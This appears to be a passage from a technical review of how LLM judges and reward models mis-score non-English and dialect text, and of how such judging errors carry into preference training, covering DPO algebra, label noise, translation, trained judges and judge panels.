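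When the question was in African American English, all 17 models still preferred a reply in mainstream English. Whether this counts as a bias depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers of the dialect thought a chatbot that used it was less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, varied the dialect of the question and kept the answer identical. Eight of ten reward models scored the answer significantly differently depending on the dialect, but the effects were small and their direction varied with the subject. On average, the models scored answers higher when questions about algorithms were in standard English and when questions about logic and planning were in African American English. When the answer was a single word or word fragment, the models gave higher scores to those found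 only in the dialect texts than to those found only in the standard texts. A penalty on a whole answer therefore can't be explained just by low scores for individual dialect words.

Changes of style within standard English can also affect judges' verdicts. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues had six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, check 300 answers, many of them financial or other regulated advice. The judges also checked ten English rewordings of each answer, some more formal or conversational and others shorter or longer, and translations into five languages. When judging whether an answer included warnings or an explanation, they were often less consistent across the English rewordings than across the translations. Some rewordings may have changed the answer's content, since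 shortening an answer can remove a warning.

These preferences may come partly from how training text is selected. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Gururangan and colleagues, which found that automated quality filters were disproportionately likely to reject non-standard writing. Models later trained on the filtered text have less chance to learn non-standard varieties.

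Models also judge the people who use a dialect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models judged speakers of African American English and Nigerian Pidgin less favourably than speakers of standard American English in questions about housing. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) describes similar results for Bavarian and Alemannic German. The models in these studies weren't judging answers, but scoring replies on whether they sound professional or trustworthy might bring out the same associations.

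### Mixed languages and second-language writers

Many Yoruba speakers mix English words into their sentences. The Straattaal study cites evidence that models perform worse on mixed-language input, but that evidence doesn't show whether a judge will score a mixed answer too high or too low. By inference, the English words might raise the score because the judge can read them, or lower it because the judge might treat stray foreign words as a fault, as MM-Eval does in one of its tasks.

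The direction of any bias is just as uncertain for second-language writing. An English speaker's Yoruba may follow English word order, which would help if judges favour text close to English, but it may also contain grammatical errors that a judge marks down. Jiao and colleagues had LLMs score American students' Mandarin, but without comparable essays by native speakers, the scores can't show whether the LLMs were biased. A fair test would also have to separate language from content, because a judge may be right to mark down poor grammar in a language examination but would be wrong to lower a score for medical accuracy because of it.

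### Which preferences a team can expect

Familiarity made some human raters more generous towards learners of English. An LLM's training data usually contains more standard English than anything else, so the same tendency would work against most other kinds of writing.

The most predictable problem for the health assistant is that most judges will lean towards the English answer when an English question has one answer in English and one in Yoruba. If the question is in Yoruba, the preferred language depends on the judge. When both answers are in Yoruba, a judge is more likely to choose the faulty one than when both are in English, whether or not translationese is the reason. The evidence doesn't support a similar prediction for dialects, because the direction of the preference changed with the model, the task and how the researchers produced the text.

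The team can avoid most mixed-language comparisons by first checking the language of each answer and rejecting any in the wrong language. But the check can go wrong on mixed text, as it did with Ej Zhou and colleagues' mixed Hindi and English prompts.

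## How judging errors enter preference training

A judging error makes the team's measurements of its health assistant wrong, and if the team also trains the assistant on the judge's verdicts, the error can change what the assistant writes in Yoruba. The algebra behind this is fairly simple, but experiments are scarcer, and most relied on another LLM judge to measure the result.

### From verdicts to a training signal

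Preference training usually starts from pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Bradley and Terry proposed the standard model of such comparisons in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score, or reward r:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If answer A's reward is 1 higher than answer B's, the probability that A wins is σ(1), or about 73%. This is the pass-or-fail Rasch model with B's reward in place of the rater's severity.

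Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the formula in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to the pairs. They then let the assistant write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the assistant to maximise:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving them.

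Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model, because it treats the assistant itself as one:

r = β × log(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability under the starting model)

Training adjusts the assistant until these rewards predict which answer in each pair was preferred. In both methods, an LLM judge or an existing reward model, rather than a person, can label the pairs.

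### When a language offset cancels and when it returns

An offset that shifts the scores of two answers in the same language equally doesn't change which one the judge labels as preferred. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott built *CROCO*, their method for multilingual DPO, on this property. They argue that a reward model only has to rank answers consistently within each language, even if its scores aren't comparable between languages.

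Reinforcement learning can cancel an offset too. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. Rewards of 2, 3 and 4 become −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do rewards of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The division also undoes central tendency, since 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2 give the same result. But it magnifies noise. If a judge can't tell three Yoruba answers apart and scores them 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, the rewards become −0.7, −0.7 and 1.4, and the random difference affects training as strongly as a real one would. This follows from the formula, and none of the experiments below tested it.

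The offset matters again when answers to the same prompt are in different languages. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that the model training aims for gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled. Suppose an assistant replies in the wrong language 1% of the time, and the judge scores that language 0.5 higher for the same content. With β at 0.1, the odds of a wrong-language reply grow by a factor of e^5, or about 148, and its share rises from 1% to 60%. Real training usually stops short of that point. Ej Zhou and colleagues warn that models may learn to earn higher rewards by switching languages, but they didn't train a model to test this.

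*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) studied models that drifted away from the prompt's language during training, on tests that included school mathematics in Ukrainian. The main reward was for correct answers, so drift can happen without a biased judge. One remedy was a bonus of 0.5 times the share of words in the right language. If a judge favored the wrong language, the bonus would outweigh that offset only if the offset was smaller than 0.5.

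Filtering by a single score threshold also brings the offset back, so a team would train on a larger share of the bad answers in languages that the judge scores generously. Requiring a minimum gap between the scores of the two answers in a pair is safer, because the offset cancels. *SAGA* (2026), which trained models to write better Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian, used such a rule. But central tendency narrows gaps, so by inference the rule would discard more pairs in a language where the judge scores everything alike.

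Pooling rewards across languages is a third way for judging errors to enter preference training. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) rewards answers for their similarity to a reference text, and finds that similarity scores vary between language pairs even when the texts mean the same thing. The method therefore estimates typical scores for each language pair from 30 translated equivalents and a set of mismatched texts, and uses them to correct the raw rewards before training.

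*CROCO* also pools answers. In its multilingual version, the preferred and rejected answers can be in different languages, so scores must be comparable across languages as well as consistent within each one. The reward model's averages for the seven languages differed by at most 0.9 points, against a typical spread of about 6 within a language, which suggests a small offset. However, that spread covers answers to many different prompts, and if answers to the same prompt score closer together, 0.9 points could decide more pairs than the comparison implies. All seven were also European languages with plenty of text.

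### What random errors cost

Suppose the better of two answers deserves to win with probability p, and a judge flips a share ε of the labels at random. The share of labels that favour the better answer is then:

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Training can only learn from how far the share of labels favoring one response over another is from one half. If the judge flips each label with probability ε, the flips multiply that distance by 1 − 2ε. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as much data, so the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε)².

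| Labels flipped | Signal left | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |
| 50% | 0% | No number is enough |

If a judge labels 90% of English pairs and 60% of Yoruba pairs correctly, the model needs about 16 times as many Yoruba labels as English labels to learn equally well in both languages. A training set with equal numbers of both would look balanced, but the model would learn far less about Yoruba from it.

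Chowdhury and colleagues proved a result of the same form. For a simplified kind of model and a known flip rate, they showed that training with a corrected formula leaves a gap to the best possible model of at most the order of

1 ÷ (1 − 2ε) × √(number of parameters ÷ number of labels)

Keeping this limit constant requires 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. It is an upper limit, so real training may need fewer.

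Flips also distort what ordinary DPO learns from unlimited data. If the better answer deserves to win 90% of the time, the true difference in reward is 2.2. With 20% of labels flipped, it wins only 74% of the time and the learned difference is 1.05. The order is right, but the model learns a much weaker preference. Chowdhury and colleagues correct for this by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

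corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed] ÷ (1 − 2ε)

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss with clean labels. A multilingual team would need a separate error rate ε for each language, because a single average rate would correct too much in English and too little in Yoruba.

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) flipped 10–30% of the labels in the English data used to train a small Qwen model. With ordinary DPO, the model's quality fell steadily as the share of flipped labels rose.

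In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used more realistic errors. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, using 500 human-labelled pairs, and had it label 50,000 more. On one set of English conversations, its labels matched the human ones only 57–62% of the time. DPO on those 50,000 labels worked about as well as DPO on between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. The algebra predicts about 1,000 to 2,900. The close match may be partly luck, since the human labels were noisy too (annotators agreed about 63% of the time) and an LLM judged the results.

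Galatolo and Beloucif also tried label smoothing, which makes DPO treat every label as less than certain. With smoothing, their smallest model lost 33% of comparisons against a model trained on all 50,000 human labels, down from 63%. Most of the avoided losses became ties, and its win rate rose only from 17% to 25%.

### Errors that more data teaches better

Unlike random errors, a judge's systematic preference does not average out as the number of labels grows. Suppose a judge adds 1 to the reward of any Yoruba answer that reads like translated English. When the natural answer is better by 0.5, the judge will rate the other one 0.5 higher and choose it 62% of the time instead of 38%. With 100 such pairs, chance might hide the bias. With 10,000, training will reproduce the bonus almost exactly, because the rewards that best fit the labels include it. The judge's overall accuracy may still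 look good, since the bonus mostly changes the verdict on close pairs.

Methods that look for flipped labels are a poor defence against consistent judge bias. Luo and colleagues' method weights each label and lowers the weight when the trained model strongly contradicts the label. It starts from an ordinary DPO fit, and the proof that it works requires that fit to point in the right direction. If most of the Yoruba labels reflect the judge's bias, the fit will too, and the method may then give too little weight to the minority of labels that were correct.

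Luo and colleagues also show that a single label gives little evidence of whether it was flipped. Even someone who knew the true rewards, and thought a flip as likely as not, would misjudge whether a label was flipped 12% of the time when the two answers' rewards differed by 2, and 50% of the time when they were equal.

*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) examined rewards from a program that checks whether a model's final answer exactly matches the answer key. On the live outputs of three models, the program never rewarded a wrong answer, but it did reject correct ones. The rejection rate varied by language because the models formatted their answers differently in each one. A fixed test had missed this because it used the same formats in every language. Comparing only the digits would have recovered nearly all the rejected answers.

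A team might test an LLM judge on carefully matched answers and find no difference between languages, then use it to train an assistant whose Yoruba answers have a feature the judge scores down. The assistant would learn to avoid that feature, whether or not Yoruba readers minded it.

The task can also cause one-sided errors. In *R3S* (2026), models earned rewards for translating mathematics problems if the translation led to the right solution. A correct translation could therefore earn nothing if the problem was too hard. Keeping only problems that the model could solve in English cut the rate of wrongly withheld rewards by 26.1 percentage points, but the rate of undeserved rewards by only 3.1 points.

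### Transferring a reward model from English

Labelled preferences are rare outside English, so developers often use a reward model trained on English preference pairs to label answers in other languages. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, compared such models with ones trained in the target language. They translated 86,000 English pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained reward models on each translation. On a translated version of RewardBench, the English-trained models were 2.6 to 6.0 points more accurate than the target-language models in all four languages.

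Hong and colleagues think English training does the least damage to what the underlying model has learned about other languages. A simpler explanation could be that the English pairs were originals and the others were machine translations. Pairs collected from Korean speakers might have worked better than translated Korean ones.

They then used both kinds of reward model to label answers by Qwen2.5-7B, and trained that model with DPO on each set of labels. The English-trained labeller produced the better assistant in three languages and tied in Chinese. In Chinese, the English-trained reward models were more accurate overall but 11 to 14 points less accurate on chat. The final test consisted of general instructions, much like chat, so accuracy on chat may have mattered more than overall accuracy.

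Training on English transferred badly to judging whether text sounds native. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of answers in 47 language varieties and trained judges on them. A judge trained only on the English ratings did worse across the languages than the same model with no training on the ratings. This suggests that standards for correct reasoning carry over from English better than standards for natural Yoruba.

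### Who labelled and who judged

A judge that both labels the training data and grades the result can hide its own bias. If it prefers long answers, training makes the answers longer, and the judge then reports an improvement:

apparent gain = real gain + judge's bonus for a feature × increase in that feature

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) deliberately used different models to label the training data and judge the results. They trained Aya 23 8B with labels from Cohere's reward model, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers with those of the original model. With 50,000 pairs in total, DPO's win rate was 43.3% when all the pairs were in English and 47.0% when they covered 23 languages. Ties count for neither side, so a rate below 50% can still be an improvement. The best result, 54.4%, came from RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares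 each new answer with others to the same prompt.

The reward model and GPT-4 Turbo agreed on 87.3% of a sample of pairs, but this may be weak evidence of how well either read the languages. In each pair, Command R+ had written one answer directly in the language, while Command had written the other in English and a program had translated it. The reward model ranked the translated answer as worse in 91% of the training pairs. Two judges that each picked Command R+ that often, for whatever reason, would agree about 84% of the time by chance.

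Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, trained a model on preferences between its own answers, without an outside labeller. They started with a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO in English and used DPO's formula to calculate a reward from it. The model wrote ten answers to each prompt in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. They scored each answer with the instruction in English, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair. After two rounds, the model's win rate rose by an average of 12.7 points, or 6.0 after a correction for answer length.

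GPT-4o agreed with 61–69% of the labels in the four languages other than English, based on 100 pairs in each. When the researchers translated the answers into English before scoring them, agreement fell to 46–48%, no better than guessing. Training still seemed to help, although even the better method got about a third of its labels wrong if GPT-4o was right.

*CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) took its preference labels from human translators' corrections of machine translations, with the corrected version as the preferred answer and the raw one as the rejected answer. The training set had only 800 pairs in eight languages. CAPO adds a term to the loss that is meant to reflect how confident the model is in each preference. On held-out pairs, the model trained with CAPO ranked the correction higher 16% more often on average than the model trained with DPO, though it did worse in English.

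It isn't clear why this works. The added term is the log-probability of the preferred answer divided by that of the rejected one. Log-probabilities are negative, so the printed ratio falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer, contrary to the paper's explanation. The ratio also lacks the main protection of a difference, which stays the same when the same amount is added to both log-probabilities. Human labels aren't always informative either. In one of the paper's two printed examples, the preferred and rejected German sentences are identical.

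*CROCO* took its labels from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and had two judges compare each trained model with its original. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B preferred the trained version of a small Aya model in all seven languages, with win rates from 55.5% in English to 66.3% in Dutch. With Magistral Small as the judge, the same model's win rates were only 47.4% in English and 53.7% in Dutch.

The first judge and the reward model both come from the Qwen family, so they may share preferences. Magistral is also a less accurate judge than the first, and random errors pull any win rate towards 50%. But if both judges were as accurate on these answers as on M-RewardBench, Magistral's lower accuracy would have shrunk the Dutch lead only from 16 points to about 12. The lead fell to under 4, and the English win became a loss, which lower accuracy alone could not have caused. On tests with fixed answers, which need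 no judge, the larger of the two trained models beat its original version in 10 of 14 comparisons, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 3.6.

In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) set the order of answers across languages themselves instead of having a judge compare them. For each prompt they ranked four answers: the better one in the target language, the better one in English, the worse one in the target language and the worse one in English. The quality labels came from an existing set of AI judgements of English answers. The model gpt-5-chat both translated the answers and judged the trained models, so the judging may have favoured its own style of Swahili or Bengali.

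The table below gives that judge's verdicts on Llama 3 8B, as length-controlled win rates against the same model without preference training:

| Training | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 60.2% | 59.2% | 65.0% | 46.2% | 34.8% |
| Four-answer ranking | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.5% | 61.8% | 53.9% |

Ordinary DPO made the model worse in Swahili and Bengali, the two languages with the least text. Every language used the same English labels, so the cause can't be a labeller that couldn't read Swahili or Bengali. Perhaps it was the translations, the model's weak command of the languages or the judge. An assistant's poor performance in a low-resource language therefore doesn't prove that its training labels were poor.

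The four-answer ranking's large lead in Swahili also shrinks on tests with fixed answers. Four-answer ranking scored 37.0% on exam questions, against 36.0% for ordinary DPO, and 49.2% on reading comprehension, against 47.6%. The judge considered how well a model writes and whether it replies in Swahili, which these tests don't measure, so the win rate may reflect real improvements that the tests miss.

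### The one comparison with people

Whitehouse and colleagues used a Qwen3-4B judge, trained on their human ratings, as the reward model for training another copy of Qwen3-4B. That copy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the judge scored them in pairs. To evaluate the trained model, they replaced that judge with three others and also had people judge its answers in ten of the higher-resource languages.

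| Comparison in ten languages | Trained model won | Trained model lost | Average gain on a 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, trained as a judge | 69.7% | 9.6% | +0.86 |
| People | 55.7% | 35.2% | +0.36 |

People also found that the assistant had improved, but by less than half as much as the LLM judge did, and they preferred the original more than three times as often. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that judges may reward "a stylistic caricature of native-like quality".

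Separating the two roles did not prevent this. Llama 4 Scout was trained to judge on the same human ratings as the reward model, which might explain a shared bias. But GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored the gain even higher, at 1.16 points across all 47 language varieties compared with Llama 4 Scout's 0.78.

When the reward model had to predict whether people would rate the first answer higher than the second, lower or the same, its accuracy ranged from 38% in Bengali to 82% in Turkish. Neither language was among the ten in which people rated the trained model. Comparing the reward model's accuracy with the human-rated gain in each of those ten would come close to showing how much a judge's competence matters, although ten languages are few and differ in many other ways.

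None of these experiments varied only how well the labeller read each language. Hong and colleagues came closest by changing the labeller and measuring the trained model, but they covered four well-resourced languages and relied on an LLM to judge the result. A direct test would train the same model on the same Yoruba pairs several times, each time with labels from a judge of different known accuracy, and have Yoruba readers compare the resulting assistants. The figure of 16 times as many labels for Yoruba has been derived but not yet measured.

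### When the trained model becomes the next judge

A team may use its trained assistant to label the next round of data, as Yang and colleagues did. Any bias in the first labels can then return as a bias in the labeller. A simple model of this loop is:

bias in the next round = share passed on × bias now + new bias

If each model passes on half its bias and each round adds 0.2, the bias levels off at 0.4. If each model passes on all its bias, the bias grows by 0.2 every round. If each passes on more bias than it has, the growth accelerates. Accelerating growth is possible when training uses only the highest- and lowest-scoring of many answers, since these may differ most in whatever the labeller overvalues. These results are derived, and none of the studies above measured how much of a language-related bias passes from one round to the next.

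Yang and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from every reward, yet about half of the final gain disappeared when the evaluation controlled for length. Probably either something in the training loop still favoured longer answers or the final judge did.

Some evidence also suggests that training can make a model a worse judge of unusual preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif tested a small Llama model on PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries. Before instruction and preference training, the model's activations differed noticeably between preferred and rejected answers. Afterwards the difference was much smaller or absent. On standard preference data, training increased the difference. If the same happens to a model's verdicts, a second-round judge could recognise mainstream preferences better and those of Yoruba speakers worse. But the researchers measured activations,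 not the verdicts of successive judges.

A feedback loop can also form within a single training run, when a fixed reward model keeps scoring new answers from the assistant. *CROCO* compared this with labelling all the answers in advance. On Danish tests, labelling in advance raised the model's score by about 0.6 points, while continuous scoring changed it by no more than 0.2. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the loop amplifying the reward model's biases, but they tested only one language and didn't measure the biases. Dang and colleagues found that continuous scoring did better, by up to 10.6 points. They relied on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, whereas the *CROCO* comparison used tests with fixed answers, so the two results may not conflict.

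Labels that don't come from an LLM judge can limit how far a bias spreads. *CAPO* used corrected translations. *SAGA* rewarded text using a parser (a program that analyses grammatical structure) and a measure of varied vocabulary, which improved grammar in all three Nordic languages without human preference labels. A parser makes systematic errors too, but they are unlikely to be the same as an LLM judge's. A model could still learn to write whatever is easiest to parse, and a parser doesn't check whether content is correct, such as the advice about the grandchild's fever.

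## Prompting, translating, training and combining judges

A team whose judge handles Yoruba badly can reword the judge's instructions, translate the answers into English, train a judge for Yoruba, or combine several verdicts. Each approach has improved judges in some experiments and failed in others.

### Rewording the instructions

New instructions can't teach a judge Yoruba, but they may help it use what it knows. In the broadest test so far, Mehrabi and colleagues gave four open-weight judges nine kinds of instructions:

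| Strategy | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Scores the text from a rubric alone |
| Few-shot | Also sees a good and a bad example with their scores |
| Prometheus-style | Scores and justifies each criterion before giving an overall score |
| Chain-of-thought | Reasons step by step before scoring |
| Role | Plays a professional evaluator of the language |
| Self-consistency | Reasons and scores three times, and the most common score counts |
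| Cross-lingual | Follows English instructions that warn against marking down text for not being English |
| Monolingual | Follows instructions translated into the language of the text |
| Translate-then-evaluate | Translates the text into English, then scores it |

The texts were translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to mathematics problems, in 27 languages. The study tested some strategies on only some of the tasks, but it produced 1,068,528 valid scores. Most texts were human-written references, so a fall in score probably means the judge made a mistake. A rise is harder to interpret, because it could also come from a judge that gives every text a high score.

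Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3 27B's mean score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse 32B's by 0.32, on identical texts. The means of the two Qwen 2.5 judges fell by 0.20 and 0.10. Because these changes partly offset each other, the average change over all four judges is only +0.05, which understates how much the language of the instructions can affect a single judge's scores.

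The effect of a prompting strategy depended on the judge, which is called an interaction. If a strategy shifted every judge's scores by the same amount, the interaction would be zero. In this study, the judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores, the strategy for 1.2% and the interaction for 5.6%. A strategy's effect on one judge's scores was therefore a poor guide to its effect on another's.

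Averaging over languages also hides differences. With translated instructions, Aya's mean rose by 0.22 in Spanish but fell by 1.20 in Swahili and 1.56 in Hausa. Faulty translations probably can't explain every fall, because the smaller Qwen judge lost 0.91 points in Spanish, where the researchers had verified the translation.

Gemma's gain may have little to do with language. It was measured against zero-shot instructions, which Gemma may have handled badly. Under those instructions it gave unusually low scores, such as an average of 2.29 for correct answers to questions, and the other strategies also brought its scores into line with the other judges'.

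Human scores are a better test, and Mehrabi and colleagues had them for 12,565 machine translations covering eleven African languages. The table shows each judge's rank correlation with people:

| Strategy | Aya 32B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 |
| Cross-lingual | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 |
| Monolingual | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 |
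| Translate-then-evaluate | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 |

Translated instructions worked best for Gemma and worst for Aya. Role prompting was the safest choice, with the highest average across this test and two English ones. These correlations pool all eleven languages, so a judge could get part of its score by rating languages with worse translations lower, even if it couldn't tell good translations from bad ones within any language.

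Chain-of-thought may make scores a little more consistent across languages, but it did not reliably bring the judges' scores closer to people's. On summaries, the spread of the language averages was 2.1% of their mean with chain-of-thought and 2.5% with few-shot instructions. Chain-of-thought seemed much more consistent than any other strategy in the overall results, but the researchers didn't use it on translations, where scores differed most between languages. English also had its largest advantage with chain-of-thought, scoring 0.21 points above the low-resource languages on average.

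### Translating the answers into English

Translation is meant to help a judge that can identify the right treatment for a fever in English but not in Yoruba. At most, it can raise the judge's accuracy in the other language to its accuracy in English. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) measured that difference for Chinese, using the same answer pairs in both languages. GPT-4.1 Mini was right on 78.8% of the English pairs and 72.8% of the Chinese ones, and DeepSeek on 90.5% and 87.8%. A perfect translation would therefore have added only about six points for GPT-4.1 Mini and three for DeepSeek. Translation could help more in Yoruba, where some judges' accuracy is close to chance, but Yoruba is also harder to translate well.

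Translation removes much of what a judge of Yoruba writing should assess. The informal *o* and the respectful *ẹ* both become "you", so a rude answer and a polite one look the same. A translator may also correct mistakes, such as a wrong tone mark that turns one word into another, and the judge will never see them. Translation can also add errors, for example by dropping a "not" from medical advice.

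In the table above, all four judges agreed less with people when they translated first. This was a hard test for the method, because the task was to rate translations and people had scored them partly on fluency in the African language. The judges also did their own translating, so a judge that misread the text would have scored its own misreading. The prompt included the English source, so a judge could also have been influenced by what the text was supposed to say, though the study didn't test this.

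Yang and colleagues also had poor results with translation. When they translated the answers, their reward agreed with GPT-4o no more often than chance, compared with 54–57% of the time when question and answer stayed in the original language. However, their reward measures how preference training changed the probability of an exact wording, which translation replaces. A prompted judge, which evaluates meaning, might be less affected. The comparison also used test pairs selected by a rival method that translated only the question.

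*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared a prompted judge's scores for original answers with its scores for their English translations. The two sets were similar in most high- and mid-resource languages. Translation changed the results most in Zulu, the lowest-resource language, where the translated answers seemed on average more willing to limit rights and received more extreme scores. The comparison can't show which Zulu scores were right.

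A team could still use translation to check medical content, as long as a separate, well-tested system does the translating. The team would then need another way to judge the Yoruba itself.

### Training a judge

To train a judge, developers show an ordinary LLM thousands of examples, each with a question, an answer, a rubric, written feedback and a score. They adjust the model until it gives similar feedback and scores. This training mainly teaches the model to apply a rubric, though examples in many languages may also help it understand those languages better.

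Doddapaneni and colleagues built Hercule, a set of judges for Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu, by training Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 machine-translated examples per language. Hercule reads the question and answer in the original language, but its rubric and reference answer are in English. Its weighted kappa with the intended scores was 0.73, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o. Training and testing without the reference answer lowered kappa by 0.06 to 0.09.

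References may matter less for some tasks and newer judges. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash rated translations, and adding a reference changed its agreement with people only slightly and inconsistently. The original text already shows what a translation should mean, so a reference adds less than it would for an open question. Without a reference, the judge's correlation with native speakers was at least 0.73 in Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian.

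Hercule did less well outside its own test set. On answers from three ordinary models, it agreed with people better than GPT-4o did in Bengali, Telugu and Urdu, but worse in Hindi (0.53 against 0.61). With only 100 answers per language, chance could explain much of these differences. On reasoning questions, Hercule sometimes ignored the reference and worked out its own solution, which was often wrong in low-resource languages. About 20% of the Telugu examples exceeded its 4,096-token limit.

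A version of Hercule trained only on English examples had a kappa of 0.08 in Hindi, while one trained on German examples reached 0.70. In the English examples, the answer and the reference were always in the same language, so the English-trained judge may never have learned to compare across languages. Doddapaneni and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

*M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared training data translated from English with questions and answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote directly in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. In a trial with three languages and a 7-billion-parameter judge, the directly written data gave 64.8% accuracy on MM-Eval and the translated data 62.8%. English data alone gave 64.6%, so adding translated data lowered accuracy, while adding directly written data barely changed it. The translated data did slightly better on M-RewardBench,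 which is itself a translation. Changing the starting model from Mistral to Qwen 2.5 mattered far more, adding 10 points on MM-Eval and 14 on M-RewardBench.

The finished M-Prometheus 14B scored 77.3% on MM-Eval, above GPT-4o (71.9%) and the Qwen model it started from (68.2%). On M-RewardBench it did slightly worse than the Qwen model. Anugraha and colleagues later tested both on Indonesian preference pairs, where M-Prometheus 14B scored 48.2%, about the same as guessing, and the Qwen model scored 70.0%. The 7-billion-parameter version of M-Prometheus scored 60.1%, so a poor command of Indonesian can't be the whole explanation for the 14B model's low score.

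Anugraha and colleagues trained their own judge, mR3, on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the reasoning for each example. Training raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter version by 3.1 points on M-RewardBench and 2.5 on MM-Eval, but that of the 14-billion version by only 0.7 and 1.7. This kind of training seems to add less when the starting model is stronger. The 14-billion version still beat GPT-OSS-120B by an average of 0.9 points over four sets of answer pairs.

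### When a small judge matches a large one

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, trained judges on English, Spanish and Basque and tested them on two datasets, RECON and FLASK. Doddapaneni and colleagues built RECON for Hercule. GPT-4o wrote the answers in RECON to deserve particular scores, much as an earlier GPT model had done for the training data. People scored the answers in FLASK. The table gives correlations with the correct scores before and after training for two sizes of Latxa, a Llama model adapted to Basque. GPT-5.2 was not trained this way.

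| Judge | RECON, English | RECON, Spanish | RECON, Basque | FLASK, English | FLASK, Spanish | FLASK, Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B | 0.53 → 0.84 | 0.50 → 0.72 | 0.46 → 0.74 | 0.30 → 0.39 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 0.21 → 0.31 |
| Latxa 70B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.71 → 0.86 | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.59 → 0.44 | 0.48 → 0.35 | 0.42 → 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

On RECON, the small trained judge matched GPT-5.2 in English and beat it in Basque. Another table in the paper gives the small judge higher figures, 0.82 in Spanish and 0.81 in Basque, so it may have matched GPT-5.2 in Spanish too. On FLASK, it was far behind GPT-5.2 in all three languages. Training made the large Latxa worse on FLASK, partly because the model gave more and more answers a score of 5.

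A small judge can match a large closed one when the texts and rubrics closely resemble its training data. But a team that trains a judge on translated examples and tests it on similar ones might get an excellent result, then find that the judge scores their assistant's real answers inaccurately. DIBJudge, which tries to remove translationese bias, is also a trained judge, so it too needs to be tested on real answers.

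Zubiaga and colleagues also found that rubrics worked better in English than in translation on RECON. When given English rubrics, judges trained with English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73, while those trained with translated rubrics reached 0.56. On FLASK, no arrangement was clearly best.

### Panels of different judges

A panel's verdict is usually a majority vote or an average score. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time:

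0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and all make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right 70% of the time. Voting can even lower accuracy. On pairs where each judge is right 40% of the time, perhaps because all of them tend to favor the same fault, the majority of three independent votes is right 35% of the time.

Average scores have a similar limit:

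typical error of the average = typical error of one judge × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.5, combining three judges reduces the typical error by 18%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 29%. Combining judges does not reduce any bias they all share.

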